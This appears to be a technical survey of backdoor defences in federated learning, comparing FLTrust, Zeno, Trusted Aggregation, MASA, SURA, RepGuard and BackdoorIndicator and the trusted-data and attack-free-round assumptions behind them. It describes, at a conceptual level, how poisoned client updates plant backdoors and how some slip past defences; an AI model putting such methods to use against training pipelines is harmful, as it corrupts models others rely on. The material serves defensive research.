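# Attack-Free Rounds and Trusted Data in Backdoor Defences for Federated Learning

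## Federated learning, backdoors and the need for a benign reference

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations holding it. A central server sends out the current model, participants train it on their own data, and the server combines what they send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google, primarily for phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text and photos on people's phones would train keyboard and image models better than public datasets do, but much of that data is too private to collect.

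Because the server cannot see the data behind a contribution, a participant can send back an update that did not come from honest training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and act normally on others. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one attacker, selected for a single round of training, could plant a backdoor that worked on 100% of the backdoor inputs and left the model just as accurate on its main task.

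Most defences run at the server, which has to accept or reject contributions without seeing how clients produced them, so it needs a standard for what an honest contribution looks like. Published defences get that standard from very different sources, and the papers do not always make the source clear.

### One round of federated averaging

The participants are clients, and one cycle of sending, training and combining is a round. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of the clients. Each of them starts from the server's model, makes a few training passes over its own examples and returns the result. The difference between the model a client returns and the model it received is its update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the server's rule in terms of updates:

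wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σₖ nₖΔₖ) / (Σₖ nₖ)

Here wₜ is the model's parameters at round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, and nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds. The sums run over the clients picked for the round. The server learning rate η controls how far the model moves. With η = 1, the rule is McMahan and colleagues' original one, a weighted average of the returned models.

In a simple example, two clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Client A has 300 examples and returns 2.4, so its update is +0.4. Client B has 100 examples and returns 1.6, so its update is −0.4. The weighted average of the updates is (300 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.2, and with η = 1 the new parameter is 2.2. The same arithmetic applies to each of the millions of parameters in a real network.

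The weights are vulnerable because the server relies on each client to report its own nₖ truthfully. If B claims 900 examples, the average becomes −0.2 and the parameter drops to 1.8. For this reason, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client equal weight in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. With equal weights, A and B in the example cancel out and the parameter stays at 2.0. Dao and colleagues also found that some papers test against the weighted rule and others against the unweighted one, but use the same name for both.

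With equal weights, the server still cannot determine which clients are honest. It has the values +0.4 and −0.4, but B may be an attacker or an honest client with unusual data.

### Why honest clients disagree

Honest clients in federated learning commonly have unusual data. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when a client's examples do not represent the whole population's, as happens when each phone records one person's habits. Clients also hold very different amounts of data. These differences are called heterogeneity, and they are why a simple search for outliers tends to flag honest clients.

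Researchers usually simulate heterogeneity by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The parameter α sets how uneven the mixes are. The mixes become identical as α grows very large, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero. Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5 and list earlier attack and defence papers at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so two results "under non-IID data" may concern quite different problems.

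The kind of client also matters. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced the terms cross-device, for training across large numbers of phones or similar devices, and cross-silo, for training among a few organisations. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes cross-silo projects as having from two to hundreds of clients, and cross-device projects as having up to millions or more, often with less data on each client. Sun and colleagues consider ten million users, with 100 to 1,000 in each round, a realistic scale for phones.

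The server may also have less information than in the two-client example. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In the example, the server would learn the weighted total, 80, and the number of examples behind it, 400, which is enough to compute the new model. It would not see the individual updates, +0.4 and −0.4. The protocol exists because updates leak information about the data that produced them, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also prevents the server from spotting an anomalous update or tracing it to a client.

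### Why clean accuracy misses a backdoor

An operator's natural first check is main-task accuracy, the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. A drop in accuracy exposes attackers who try to ruin the model altogether, but this check rarely reveals backdoors. A clean test set does not contain the trigger, the pattern or feature that activates the backdoor, and the attacker tries to keep the model's behaviour normal on all other inputs.

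Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, ran six attacks against plain federated averaging with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Main-task accuracy was 53.27% with the four attackers and 52.71% when the experimenters left them out, which a real server could not do. The backdoored model was slightly more accurate, perhaps because the attackers' remaining clean data still helped. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, averaged 99.32% with the attackers and 0.29% without them.

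Only someone who knows the trigger can compute an attack success rate (ASR), so researchers can measure it in experiments, but the operator of a live system has no equivalent. Papers also calculate it differently. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks that several clients carry out together, counts only test inputs from outside the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a flawless ten-class model would show an ASR of about 10%. Kim and colleagues measure ASR in the last round of training, whereas Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack and also report the peak.

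Defences that accept or reject individual clients are also judged by their recall, the share of malicious updates they reject, and their false positive rate, the share of honest updates they reject. Kim and colleagues' detector reached a recall of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 1.65%. At these rates, with 16 honest and four malicious clients per round, it rejects an honest client about once every four rounds and accepts a malicious one about once every five. The backdoor still failed, with a mean ASR of 0.53%. False positive rates from different papers are not always comparable, because Dao and colleagues compute theirs only over rounds without any attacker, while *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) averages over all rounds.

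### Three sources for a standard of honesty

In the earlier example, the server that received +0.4 and −0.4 could train the model on a few clean examples of its own. If that gives +0.3, client A looks honest and B does not. FLTrust, as *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes it, computes such a reference update each round from a root dataset. This is a small clean set of examples of the training task, held by the server. Reference data is the broader term for anything the defender trusts and uses to judge updates or models. Dao and colleagues object that clean data at the server contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. The objection seems too strong for a company that already owns some suitable data, but it has force where private data were the whole reason for using federated learning. A server that cannot see its clients' data also has trouble knowing whether its own examples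 resemble them.

Alternatively, the server could use past rounds as its reference. If honest updates in the last twenty rounds all lay between +0.1 and +0.5, then an update of −0.4 stands out, even without clean examples. BaFFLe, for instance, compares each new global model with recently accepted ones. However, the earlier rounds must be honest, because if attackers contributed to them, the attackers' later updates will look ordinary.

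The server could also compare each update with the others sent in the same round, which takes at least three clients. If client C sends +0.3, B is the odd one out, but if C is B's accomplice and sends −0.35, A is. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, works this way, as do most Byzantine-robust aggregation rules, which are meant to tolerate some clients sending arbitrary values. A recent example is *FAROS* (2026), in which the server picks a core set of the clients that look most trustworthy in the round and measures the rest against it. Such methods can run from a cold start, with no trusted history in the first round, but they assume that honest clients form a recognisable majority in the current round.

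Some designs combine these sources. In *EnCAgg* (2026), the server compares clients within a round, using the gradients of at least two specific clients known beforehand to be honest as the reference. This design relies on trusted clients instead of trusted data, and that trust still has to be justified.

### Three meanings of "warm-up"

In many papers, training runs for a while before the defence or the attack fully begins. The term for this period, "warm-up" or something similar, covers three arrangements with very different consequences for security.

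In an attack-free warm-up, the opening rounds must contain no malicious updates because the defence learns from them what is normal. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) calls these "safe rounds". The server groups the updates by similarity, treats the dominant group as honest, and fits a bell curve to how similar its members are. In later rounds it rejects updates that fall too far from the centre of that curve. The paper tests 5, 10 and 15 safe rounds against attackers who flip labels rather than plant triggers. As it says, the method needs no clean auxiliary data, but the operator must be sure that nobody attacked during the safe rounds, so those rounds serve as a trusted reference.

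A buffer-filling warm-up gives a defence the history it needs to compute its scores. In the plainest version, the defence rejects nothing until it has enough history. The method can run without assuming that these rounds are clean, but the model is unprotected while the buffer fills, and anything attackers send enters the buffer. Actual methods tend to provide some protection during this period. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) leaves some checks idle until a client has appeared often enough (five times, for one of them), while other checks already operate on the current round. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, the server collects successive global models during its first 25 to 30 rounds, with attackers active in every round. It keeps only the largest cluster of client models each time, so its early protection depends on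 honest clients forming that cluster.

In the remaining meaning, the attack-free rounds are part of the experiment, not the defence. Researchers often train without an attack first and introduce the attackers later. Dao and colleagues start their CIFAR-10 tests of defences from a model already trained for 2,000 rounds with plain federated averaging, then add a "warm-up training phase" of 300 attack-free rounds with the defence switched on. They reason, sensibly, that a defence that changes how updates are combined also changes the course of training, and that it needs time to settle. The choice looks more like habit in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (2024), where the attack begins at round 50, "following prior work". In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), the warm-up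 is a calm opening period, against which the malicious client appears as a spike.

When experimenters start with attack-free rounds for convenience, a defence that learns from past rounds and needs them to be clean will do well in the test, even if no one has stated that assumption. Sameera and colleagues do make the arrangement explicit, and they keep attackers out of the safe rounds for every method they compare.

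### What to ask of a defence paper

Five questions bring most of these assumptions into the open.

1. What data does the server hold? Count everything that somebody had to know was clean, including the runs behind a threshold. Kim and colleagues need only ten clean images at the server, but they also set their cut-off using development runs that contained no attackers.

2. When does the attack start? A result from round 2,300 says little about round 1. If the attackers arrive late, check whether the defence learned anything from the rounds before them.

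3. Must the server recognise clients when they come back? McMahan and colleagues noted that averaging does not require knowing who sent an update, so clients could submit through a channel that strips identifying details. Defences that keep a record per client give this up. Subramanian and colleagues require stable pseudonyms, and *DROP* (2025) has the server add up penalty points for each client. Such records also take repeat visits to build. With ten million phones and 1,000 picked at random per round, more than four in five phones would never appear at all in 2,000 rounds.

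4. How many of a round's clients may be malicious? The share of attackers in the population does not answer this, because under random sampling the number in each round varies. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten picked per round, which is the CIFAR-10 setting of Dao and colleagues, about a third of the rounds contain no attacker and about 6% contain three or more. With 20 malicious clients, attackers make up at least half of roughly one round in forty. Lian and colleagues therefore ask authors to report how many attackers actually took part in each round.

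5. Does the server see single updates? Dao and colleagues assume that it does, and so does any method that scores clients one at a time. Secure aggregation rules those methods out as they stand. A cap on the size of each update may survive, since a client could prove cryptographically that its hidden update stays under the limit, though Sun and colleagues in 2019 still counted doing this efficiently as a research problem.

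## Defences that need clean data at the server

A server with clean examples has a trusted reference in every round, including the first, so it does not need earlier rounds to have been free of attacks. How well that reference works depends on which examples the server holds and how it uses them.

### How FLTrust weights clients

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, set out the design that later papers usually compare against. In each round the server trains the current model on its root dataset, just as a client would, which gives it an update Δ₀. It then gives each client k a trust score sₖ. The score is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

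sₖ = max(0, Δₖ · Δ₀ / (‖Δₖ‖ ‖Δ₀‖))

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Next the server stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of its own, and averages the results with the trust scores as weights:

Δ = Σₖ sₖ (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δₖ‖) Δₖ / Σₖ sₖ

The cosine guards against an attacker manipulating the direction of an update, and the rescaling guards against manipulation of its size. The server's own update is not included in the average.

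Take a model with two parameters and a server update of (1, 0). Three clients reply.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (−3, 1) | −0.95 | 0 | (−0.95, 0.32) |

A plain average of the three updates would be (−0.33, 2), which moves the first parameter in the opposite direction to the server's update because C's update is so long. FLTrust gives B and C no weight and applies (0.71, 0.71).

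C may well be an attacker, but B could be honest. Suppose the second parameter matters only for a kind of input missing from the root dataset, such as an unfamiliar style of handwriting. B holds many inputs of that kind and trains honestly, so its update moves only the second parameter. B gets no weight in this round or in any later round where its update is at right angles to the server's. The model can learn that style of handwriting only from clients like A, whose data covers both kinds of input.

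In the same example, A could use its change to the second parameter to insert a backdoor, and the server would apply that change in full. A's score of 0.71 does not reduce it, because the server divides by the sum of the scores and A is the only client left. Even if nine more clients sent (1, 0), the second parameter would still move by about 0.05 per round. FLTrust shrinks the part of an update that the root dataset cannot check, but does not remove it.

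### How large and how balanced the root dataset must be

In most of their experiments, Cao and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. The root dataset had 100 examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FLTrust had an error rate of 18% without an attack, compared with 16% for plain averaging. A backdoor attack had an ASR of 2% against FLTrust, 100% against plain averaging and 96% against a rule that takes the median of each parameter. Across six datasets, FLTrust kept the ASR of this attack at 3% or below.

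Cao and colleagues tested how much clean data the server needs by varying the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with uneven data across clients. They found that 100 examples were enough and that adding more improved results only slightly. A model that the server trained on its root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, against 5% for FLTrust. A server with clean data can therefore still need clients, because 100 digits can be enough to judge updates but far too few to train a good model.

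The mathematical guarantee covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the root examples and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, and that the loss function has a single minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks. The bound on the remaining error grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the examples for the same bound. The evidence that 100 examples are enough therefore comes from the experiments.

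Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets with the wrong mix of classes. They drew a growing share of the 100 examples from one class and split the rest evenly among the others. With ten classes, a share of 10% is balanced. The table gives error rates for two of the datasets. In the "Krum attack", the attacker crafts updates to ruin accuracy under the Krum rule, and in the "adaptive attack", the attacker does the same with full knowledge of FLTrust.

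| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| MNIST, Krum attack | 4% | 4% | 7% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust copes with moderate imbalance in the root dataset, up to about 40% from one class. An operator should worry more about 60% than about the higher percentages, where FLTrust fails completely, because good accuracy in normal operation does not show that the root dataset is adequate. On MNIST, with 60% of the root dataset from one class, the error rate is 5% without an attack and 89% under attack.

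In the same test, the ASR stayed at 6% or below on every dataset until all the root examples came from one class. Some of these low figures are little evidence that the defence worked, because a model that learns nothing does not learn the backdoor either. With 80% of the root data from one class, for example, the CIFAR-10 model had an ASR of 0% but an error rate of 90%, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes.

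### Backdoors that get past FLTrust

The low ASRs in the FLTrust paper come from a single backdoor attack, in which malicious clients enlarge their updates a hundredfold to outweigh the other clients. FLTrust's rescaling cancels this enlargement. When Cao and colleagues switched the rescaling off, the attack raised the error rate on MNIST from 5% to 94%. Their adaptive attack was a serious attempt to beat the defence, but it was designed to ruin accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

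Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, later tested FLTrust against two other backdoor attacks. One divides the trigger among several clients, and the other places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change. FLTrust delayed the backdoor in some settings but prevented it in none, even when only 10% of each round's updates were malicious.

In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Kim and colleagues gave FLTrust 500 clean images, five times the recommended number. The mean ASR over six attacks was 92.83%, and main-task accuracy fell to 27.12%, about half of what plain averaging achieved. Attackers who enlarged their updates reached an ASR of 97.43%, the same as attackers who only poisoned their data and left their updates at natural size. One would expect the two rates to match if FLTrust's rescaling worked perfectly and nothing else stopped the backdoor.

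The settings differ enough to explain part of the gap. Cao and colleagues had each client take one training step per round, whereas Kim and colleagues had clients make two full passes over very uneven data (Dirichlet α = 0.1) with 100 classes. Longer training on more uneven data probably makes honest updates point in more varied directions, so any single reference direction is less useful. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also raises a theoretical objection to FLTrust, identifying a failure mode in which it does not sufficiently limit the model's progress towards backdoored parameters.

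### Scoring updates by their effect on clean data

Instead of comparing directions, the server can try out an update and see whether the model improves. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, did this for distributed training, where workers send gradients, the slopes of the loss that tell the server which way to adjust each parameter. The server scores a gradient u as follows:

score(u) = f(w) − f(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

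Here f is the average loss on a few clean validation examples, w is the current model and γ is the learning rate. The first two terms give the drop in loss that u would produce, and the last penalises large changes with weight ρ. The server ranks the gradients by score, discards the lowest b and averages the rest. The value of b must be at least the number of faulty workers, but the server doesn't need an honest majority. In the experiments, four validation images per scoring were enough.

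The guarantee for workers with different kinds of data is much less useful for federated learning, because it assumes that the server holds the entire dataset. Xie and colleagues were thinking of projects where a coordinator gives volunteers portions of its own data. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues also found an error in the main proof. Zeno uses its validation sample to choose the next model, but the proof treats the loss on that same sample as an unbiased estimate of the model's true loss. This is the common mistake of testing a model on the data used to select it. The error undermines the proof but does not change the experimental results.

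Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the method to workers who report at different times. With nothing to rank against, the server needs a fixed threshold. It computes a gradient v on its validation data, rescales each incoming gradient g to the length of v, and accepts g if

γ(v · g) − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

The constant ε sets how much apparent harm the server tolerates. With the published settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and vectors of length 1, the threshold is −0.01. Client A from the earlier example scores about 0.07, B −0.002 and C −0.10. Zeno++ therefore accepts B at full weight, although FLTrust gives it zero weight. Zeno++ would also accept a malicious update at right angles to v.

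Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and 2,500 validation images (5% of the training set). Even when eight of the workers sent reversed and enlarged gradients, the model kept improving and did much better than one trained on the validation images alone. But Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest gradients, which are noisy and were tested against a single noisy reference. In a data centre, these rejections mostly slow training. They could do much more harm in a federated system whose clients differ, if the same unusual clients are rejected repeatedly.

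In the method of Molodtsov and colleagues, the server weights each client by how much its gradients reduce the loss on a clean trial set. It also carries forward part of the client's previous weight, which softens the test so that an honest client does not lose its standing over one unlucky gradient. The server still excludes any gradient that raises the trial loss in the current round.

All these scores measure performance on clean inputs, so an update that teaches the model both its main task and a backdoor lowers the validation loss and scores well. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ against reversed gradients and flipped labels, which both damage the main task, but not against backdoor attacks. Their results are therefore no reason to choose it as a backdoor defence.

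### Using clean data to set a cutoff

Trusted Aggregation, Lavond and colleagues' method, uses clean data to estimate how much one round of honest training can change a model. The server trains a "trusted user" model on its clean set. It then runs that model, every client's model and the latest global model on the same clean examples and records their logits. Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives each class.

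For each class, the server measures how far a model's logits have shifted from the global model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). The model's score is the highest value over all classes. The server sets a cutoff by multiplying the trusted model's score by a factor, and excludes any client that scores above it. If the trusted model scores 0.15 and the factor is 2, the cutoff is 0.30, so the server keeps a client that scores 0.25 but excludes one that scores 0.45. The method also smooths the cutoff, because an attacker may fall below it by chance in a single round.

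This method penalises unusual clients less than FLTrust does. Client B learned only about inputs missing from the clean set, so it might hardly change the model's outputs on that set, in which case it would pass. A backdoor could in principle pass the same way, but the method relies on an observation by Lavond and colleagues that backdoor training disturbs the logits on clean inputs, most of all for the attacker's target class.

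The tests of Trusted Aggregation were demanding in that the same malicious clients took part in every round from the first and made up 10%, 20% or 40% of each round's updates. The defence stopped the backdoor at all three levels on three image datasets without much loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that it can run from a cold start. The tests were much less demanding in how they distributed data among clients. The main experiments used a Dirichlet α of 10,000, which makes clients' class mixes almost identical, and the experiments on uneven data used α = 1.

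The factor also has to be chosen carefully, because it must allow for differences among honest clients that the server cannot measure from a single trusted model. If the factor is too small, the server rejects unusual honest clients, and if it is too large, the server admits attackers. Lavond and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 1.1 for STL10, a third image dataset.

### Probing each model with a few clean images

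Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) introduced MASA in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*. The server trains each client's model to increase its loss on clean, labelled images, so that the model unlearns its main task. The loss rose faster in backdoored models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor parameters being nearly inactive on clean inputs, so that unlearning affects the other parameters more.

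Honest models also unlearn at different speeds when clients hold different classes. MASA therefore mixes each client's update with the round's average, in a ratio of 70 to 30 by default, before the probe. It then compares each model's accumulated loss with the round's median and rejects models too far above it.

In tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data, MASA accepted 98.5% of honest updates and 6.8% of malicious ones. (Xu and colleagues call the second number a "false positive rate" because they count acceptance as the positive result. By the usual definition for attack detectors, MASA's false positive rate was 1.5%.) The results were sensitive to the cutoff. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations above the median, MASA accepted 72% of malicious updates.

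MASA used a "proxy" set of about 500 clean images, 1% of the training data. Xu and colleagues warn that this set must overlap with the training data, since otherwise the model unlearns an unrelated task and the probe is uninformative. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, MASA's mean ASR rose from 0.35% with 500 images to 25.57% with 120 and 80.14% with ten.

Kim and colleagues' detector, SURA, uses only ten labelled, trigger-free images and runs 12 unlearning steps on them. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the signals passing through it. The unlearning steps disturb these averages, so SURA restores them to their earlier values before measuring the loss. The measurement then reflects only the change in the parameters. With the number of steps fixed and cutoffs matched, this correction alone reduced the mean ASR from 29.00% to 0.83%. The method applies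 only to networks with batch normalisation.

SURA tests every model on the same ten images and compares the models' responses with one another, so the images do not need to represent all of CIFAR-100. They cannot, since at least 90 of its 100 classes are missing. Three further random draws of ten images gave mean ASRs between 0.44% and 0.97%. However, SURA depends on a majority of clients being honest, because it always accepts every client at or below the round's median. FLTrust has no such limit, and in Cao and colleagues' MNIST tests it remained effective with 90% of clients malicious.

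SURA's cutoff needs to be reset for each new task. This takes new attack-free development runs, which are harder to arrange than a set of ten images. When Kim and colleagues moved SURA to CIFAR-10 and a different network without resetting the cutoff, the mean ASR rose from 0.53% to 26.13%. The images must also stay secret. Attackers who knew the method but not the images reached an ASR of 0.37%, while attackers who had the exact images and could adjust both the direction and the size of their updates reached 94.91%.

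### A stricter test on network traffic

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, suspected that much of the reported success of such defences came from how researchers had tested them. Their task was intrusion detection, in which a model classifies records of network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The backdoor makes the model label malicious records as benign whenever they carry the trigger, a fixed amount added to certain features.

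The experiments used three datasets and ten clients, two of them malicious by default. The server's root dataset held at least 1,024 records and was kept separate from all client data. Feature scaling was computed from training data only. Each configuration was run with six random seeds, and the defender was not given the trigger.

Besides FLTrust, they tested their own method, RepGuard. Each round, the server briefly trains a model on the root data and scores every client's model against it. The score combines the similarity of the two models' internal features, the similarity of their outputs, and the client model's accuracy on the root data. With f attackers among ten clients, the server keeps the 10 − 2f best-scoring clients and mixes their updates with its own. The server must therefore know an upper limit for f.

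The table gives the mean ASR, as a fraction, on their main dataset at a moderate trigger strength of 1.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FLTrust | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RepGuard | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

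FLTrust gave little or no protection in most of these settings. RepGuard did better, particularly with uneven data or several attackers, but at an ASR of 0.48 the backdoor still worked on about half of the test inputs. Oddly, RepGuard did worst where client data was most even (α = 10), although outliers should be easiest to spot there. Tusar and Sazid do not rely on the exact pattern, because results varied widely between seeds. The ASR of 0.48 had a standard deviation of 0.31, and a pilot with three seeds had given 0.36. Two significance tests compared RepGuard with FLTrust at α = 0.1, and one found a clear difference (p = 0.008) while the other was borderline (p = 0.06).

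The strength of the trigger affected the ASR more than the choice of defence did. At strength 0.5, the ASR was 0.40 with plain averaging, 0.23 with FLTrust and 0.10 with RepGuard. From strength 2 upwards, it was close to 1 for all three. The defences still improved the model's ordinary performance at strength 5. The macro-F1 score, which weights all classes equally, was 0.30 with plain averaging, 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard, while the ASRs were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97 respectively.

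The other datasets gave conflicting results at that strength. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, where 96% of the traffic is benign, FLTrust lowered the ASR from nearly 1 to 0.59, and an extended version of RepGuard lowered it to 0.40. On NF-ToN-IoT, every defence had an ASR near 1, while plain averaging had 0.33. Tusar and Sazid attribute that low figure to a poor classifier rather than to robustness.

In a further test, the server was given the attacker's trigger. It added the trigger to root examples and penalised any model that switched its answer to "benign". RepGuard's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.49 to 0.12, and ordinary performance did not change. No real operator would know the trigger, so results from any defence that uses it are an upper limit on protection.

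Some defences in this family have reached near-zero ASRs without knowing the trigger, so Tusar and Sazid's further claim that such earlier results depend on knowing it is too broad. FLTrust had no access to the trigger in Cao and colleagues' tests, and its results there are more easily explained by rescaling happening to cancel the attack. SURA also worked without the trigger and kept the mean ASR over six attacks below 1% on CIFAR-100.

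Tusar and Sazid call their setting "cross-device", but with ten clients it is a small cross-silo system. Training lasted three to five rounds and used one small network and one kind of trigger. The results apply best to a handful of organisations that pool their traffic data, and they are weak evidence about a system that samples a thousand phones from millions. The separate root dataset keeps the server from judging clients with their own records, but it comes from the same data collection, so it matches client data more closely than records from an unrelated network would.

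### Whether the server may hold clean data

Zeno and similar methods handle clients whose data differ by giving the server a representative sample of all the devices' data. Molodtsov and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that it undermines the privacy gains of federated learning.

Cao and colleagues reply that the server does not need client data, because 100 examples are few enough to collect by hand. A company can pay people to label some digits. For next-word prediction, they say, Google has its own employees type with Gboard, its phone keyboard. This answers the privacy objection, since nobody's private data leaves a phone. Methods of this kind still reduce privacy in another way, because the server must see each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

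The reply is much weaker on representativeness. In the experiments that found 100 examples sufficient, Cao and colleagues drew them at random from the clients' pooled data. A real server cannot do that, and examples produced by employees would differ from the clients' data. The tests with a skewed class mix cover one kind of difference, but every image still came from the same collection as the clients' images. The published results do not show how FLTrust behaves when the root examples have the right classes but come from different writers or cameras, or use different vocabulary, than the clients' data.

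Collecting more of the same data would not necessarily help. Molodtsov and colleagues' own method also uses a trial set at the server, and they consider a small public or synthetic one practical. Their error bound has one term for the limited size of the trial set, which shrinks roughly as 1/N for N examples, and another for the differences between clients, which does not shrink as N grows.

Collecting the data by hand gives the operator control over it. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which could happen through examples taken from the internet or through an insider. SURA also needs its images to stay secret, and a small private set is easier to guard.

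### Where a clean set is feasible, and how a mismatch would show

A hand-made root dataset is most plausible where ordinary people can produce and label the inputs and those inputs look much the same everywhere. Digits and everyday objects meet both conditions, as do phone sensor readings that show whether the owner is walking or sitting, which volunteers can record in an afternoon. Keyboard text needs no labelling, because the next word is the label, but text written by staff will cover only the languages and topics they use themselves.

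Clean medical images are harder to collect. One of Cao and colleagues' six datasets consists of tissue samples from colorectal cancer patients, which office staff could neither produce nor label. A hospital in a cross-silo project could contribute a root dataset, but the server would then evaluate every other hospital's updates against data from one hospital's patients and equipment. In intrusion detection, important classes can be extremely rare. NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 contains five examples of worms, and a server cannot build a balanced root dataset when a class is that rare.

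An operator cannot rely on overall accuracy to reveal a mismatch between the root dataset and clients' data. A test set that the same staff collected in the same way has the same gaps as the root dataset. Overall accuracy can also look acceptable in a vulnerable system. FLTrust's MNIST results included a 5% error rate in a system that would have collapsed under attack. A better check is to measure accuracy on clients' own devices and break it down by language, region or device type. If the defence keeps rejecting honest clients from one group, the model should be noticeably less accurate for that group than under plain averaging.

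Under FLTrust, a group of clients whose trust scores are at or near zero in round after round is either a large coordinated attack or a population that the root dataset doesn't cover. Adding a few clean examples from that population to the root dataset would help to distinguish the two, because honest clients' scores should then rise. The total number of rejections is less informative, since Zeno++ rejected about half of all honest gradients in the experiments in its paper.

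Before launch, the operator can test the effect of the mismatch in simulation by building the root dataset from one group's data, training on clients from all the groups, and repeating the run with simulated attackers. The attack runs are essential because, in Cao and colleagues' tests, a root dataset with 60% of its examples from one class looked adequate until an attack began.

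## Replacing clean task data with other references

A server without clean examples of its own task can test updates with unrelated images, a model that someone else trained, examples it reconstructs from the training run, or the clients' own data. Papers often call such defences "data-free", which usually means only that the server holds no clean task data. The server must still trust something else with each substitute, and it needs the least trust when it uses unrelated images and the most when it asks clients to check one another.

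### Planting a test in the model

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the clients' training data. For example, to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier, the server can hold images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The images can be public, and nobody has to check whether they resemble the clients' data.

The method relies on the observation that training a model on a new backdoor can help preserve an older one aimed at the same class. Li and Dai trained a CIFAR-10 model on two backdoors in turn, both leading to the same class. Cars in front of striped walls triggered the first, and a pattern of pixels triggered the second. The first backdoor faded quickly once its training stopped, but it lasted much longer if training on the second followed. The likely reason is that triggered inputs are all unlike ordinary training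 data, so training on the second backdoor also reinforces the first. Li and Dai caution that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

The server therefore plants a harmless backdoor of its own, the indicator task, and checks which clients keep it alive. Each round has four steps:

1. The server takes 800 unrelated images and gives each a random label from the real task's classes.
2. It trains the global model on them for 200 steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters.
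3. The selected clients train this modified model on their own data and return it.
4. For each class, the server measures how often the returned model still gives the planted label. It rejects the client if the figure for any class exceeds a threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10.

With ten classes, each label covers about 80 images. Honest training should make the model forget most of them. If a client's model still classifies 78 of the 80 images labelled "bird" as birds, its score is 97.5%, so the server rejects it and suspects a backdoor aimed at "bird". The server does not need to know the trigger or the target class in advance. It does not compare clients with one another, so the check itself does not require an honest majority.

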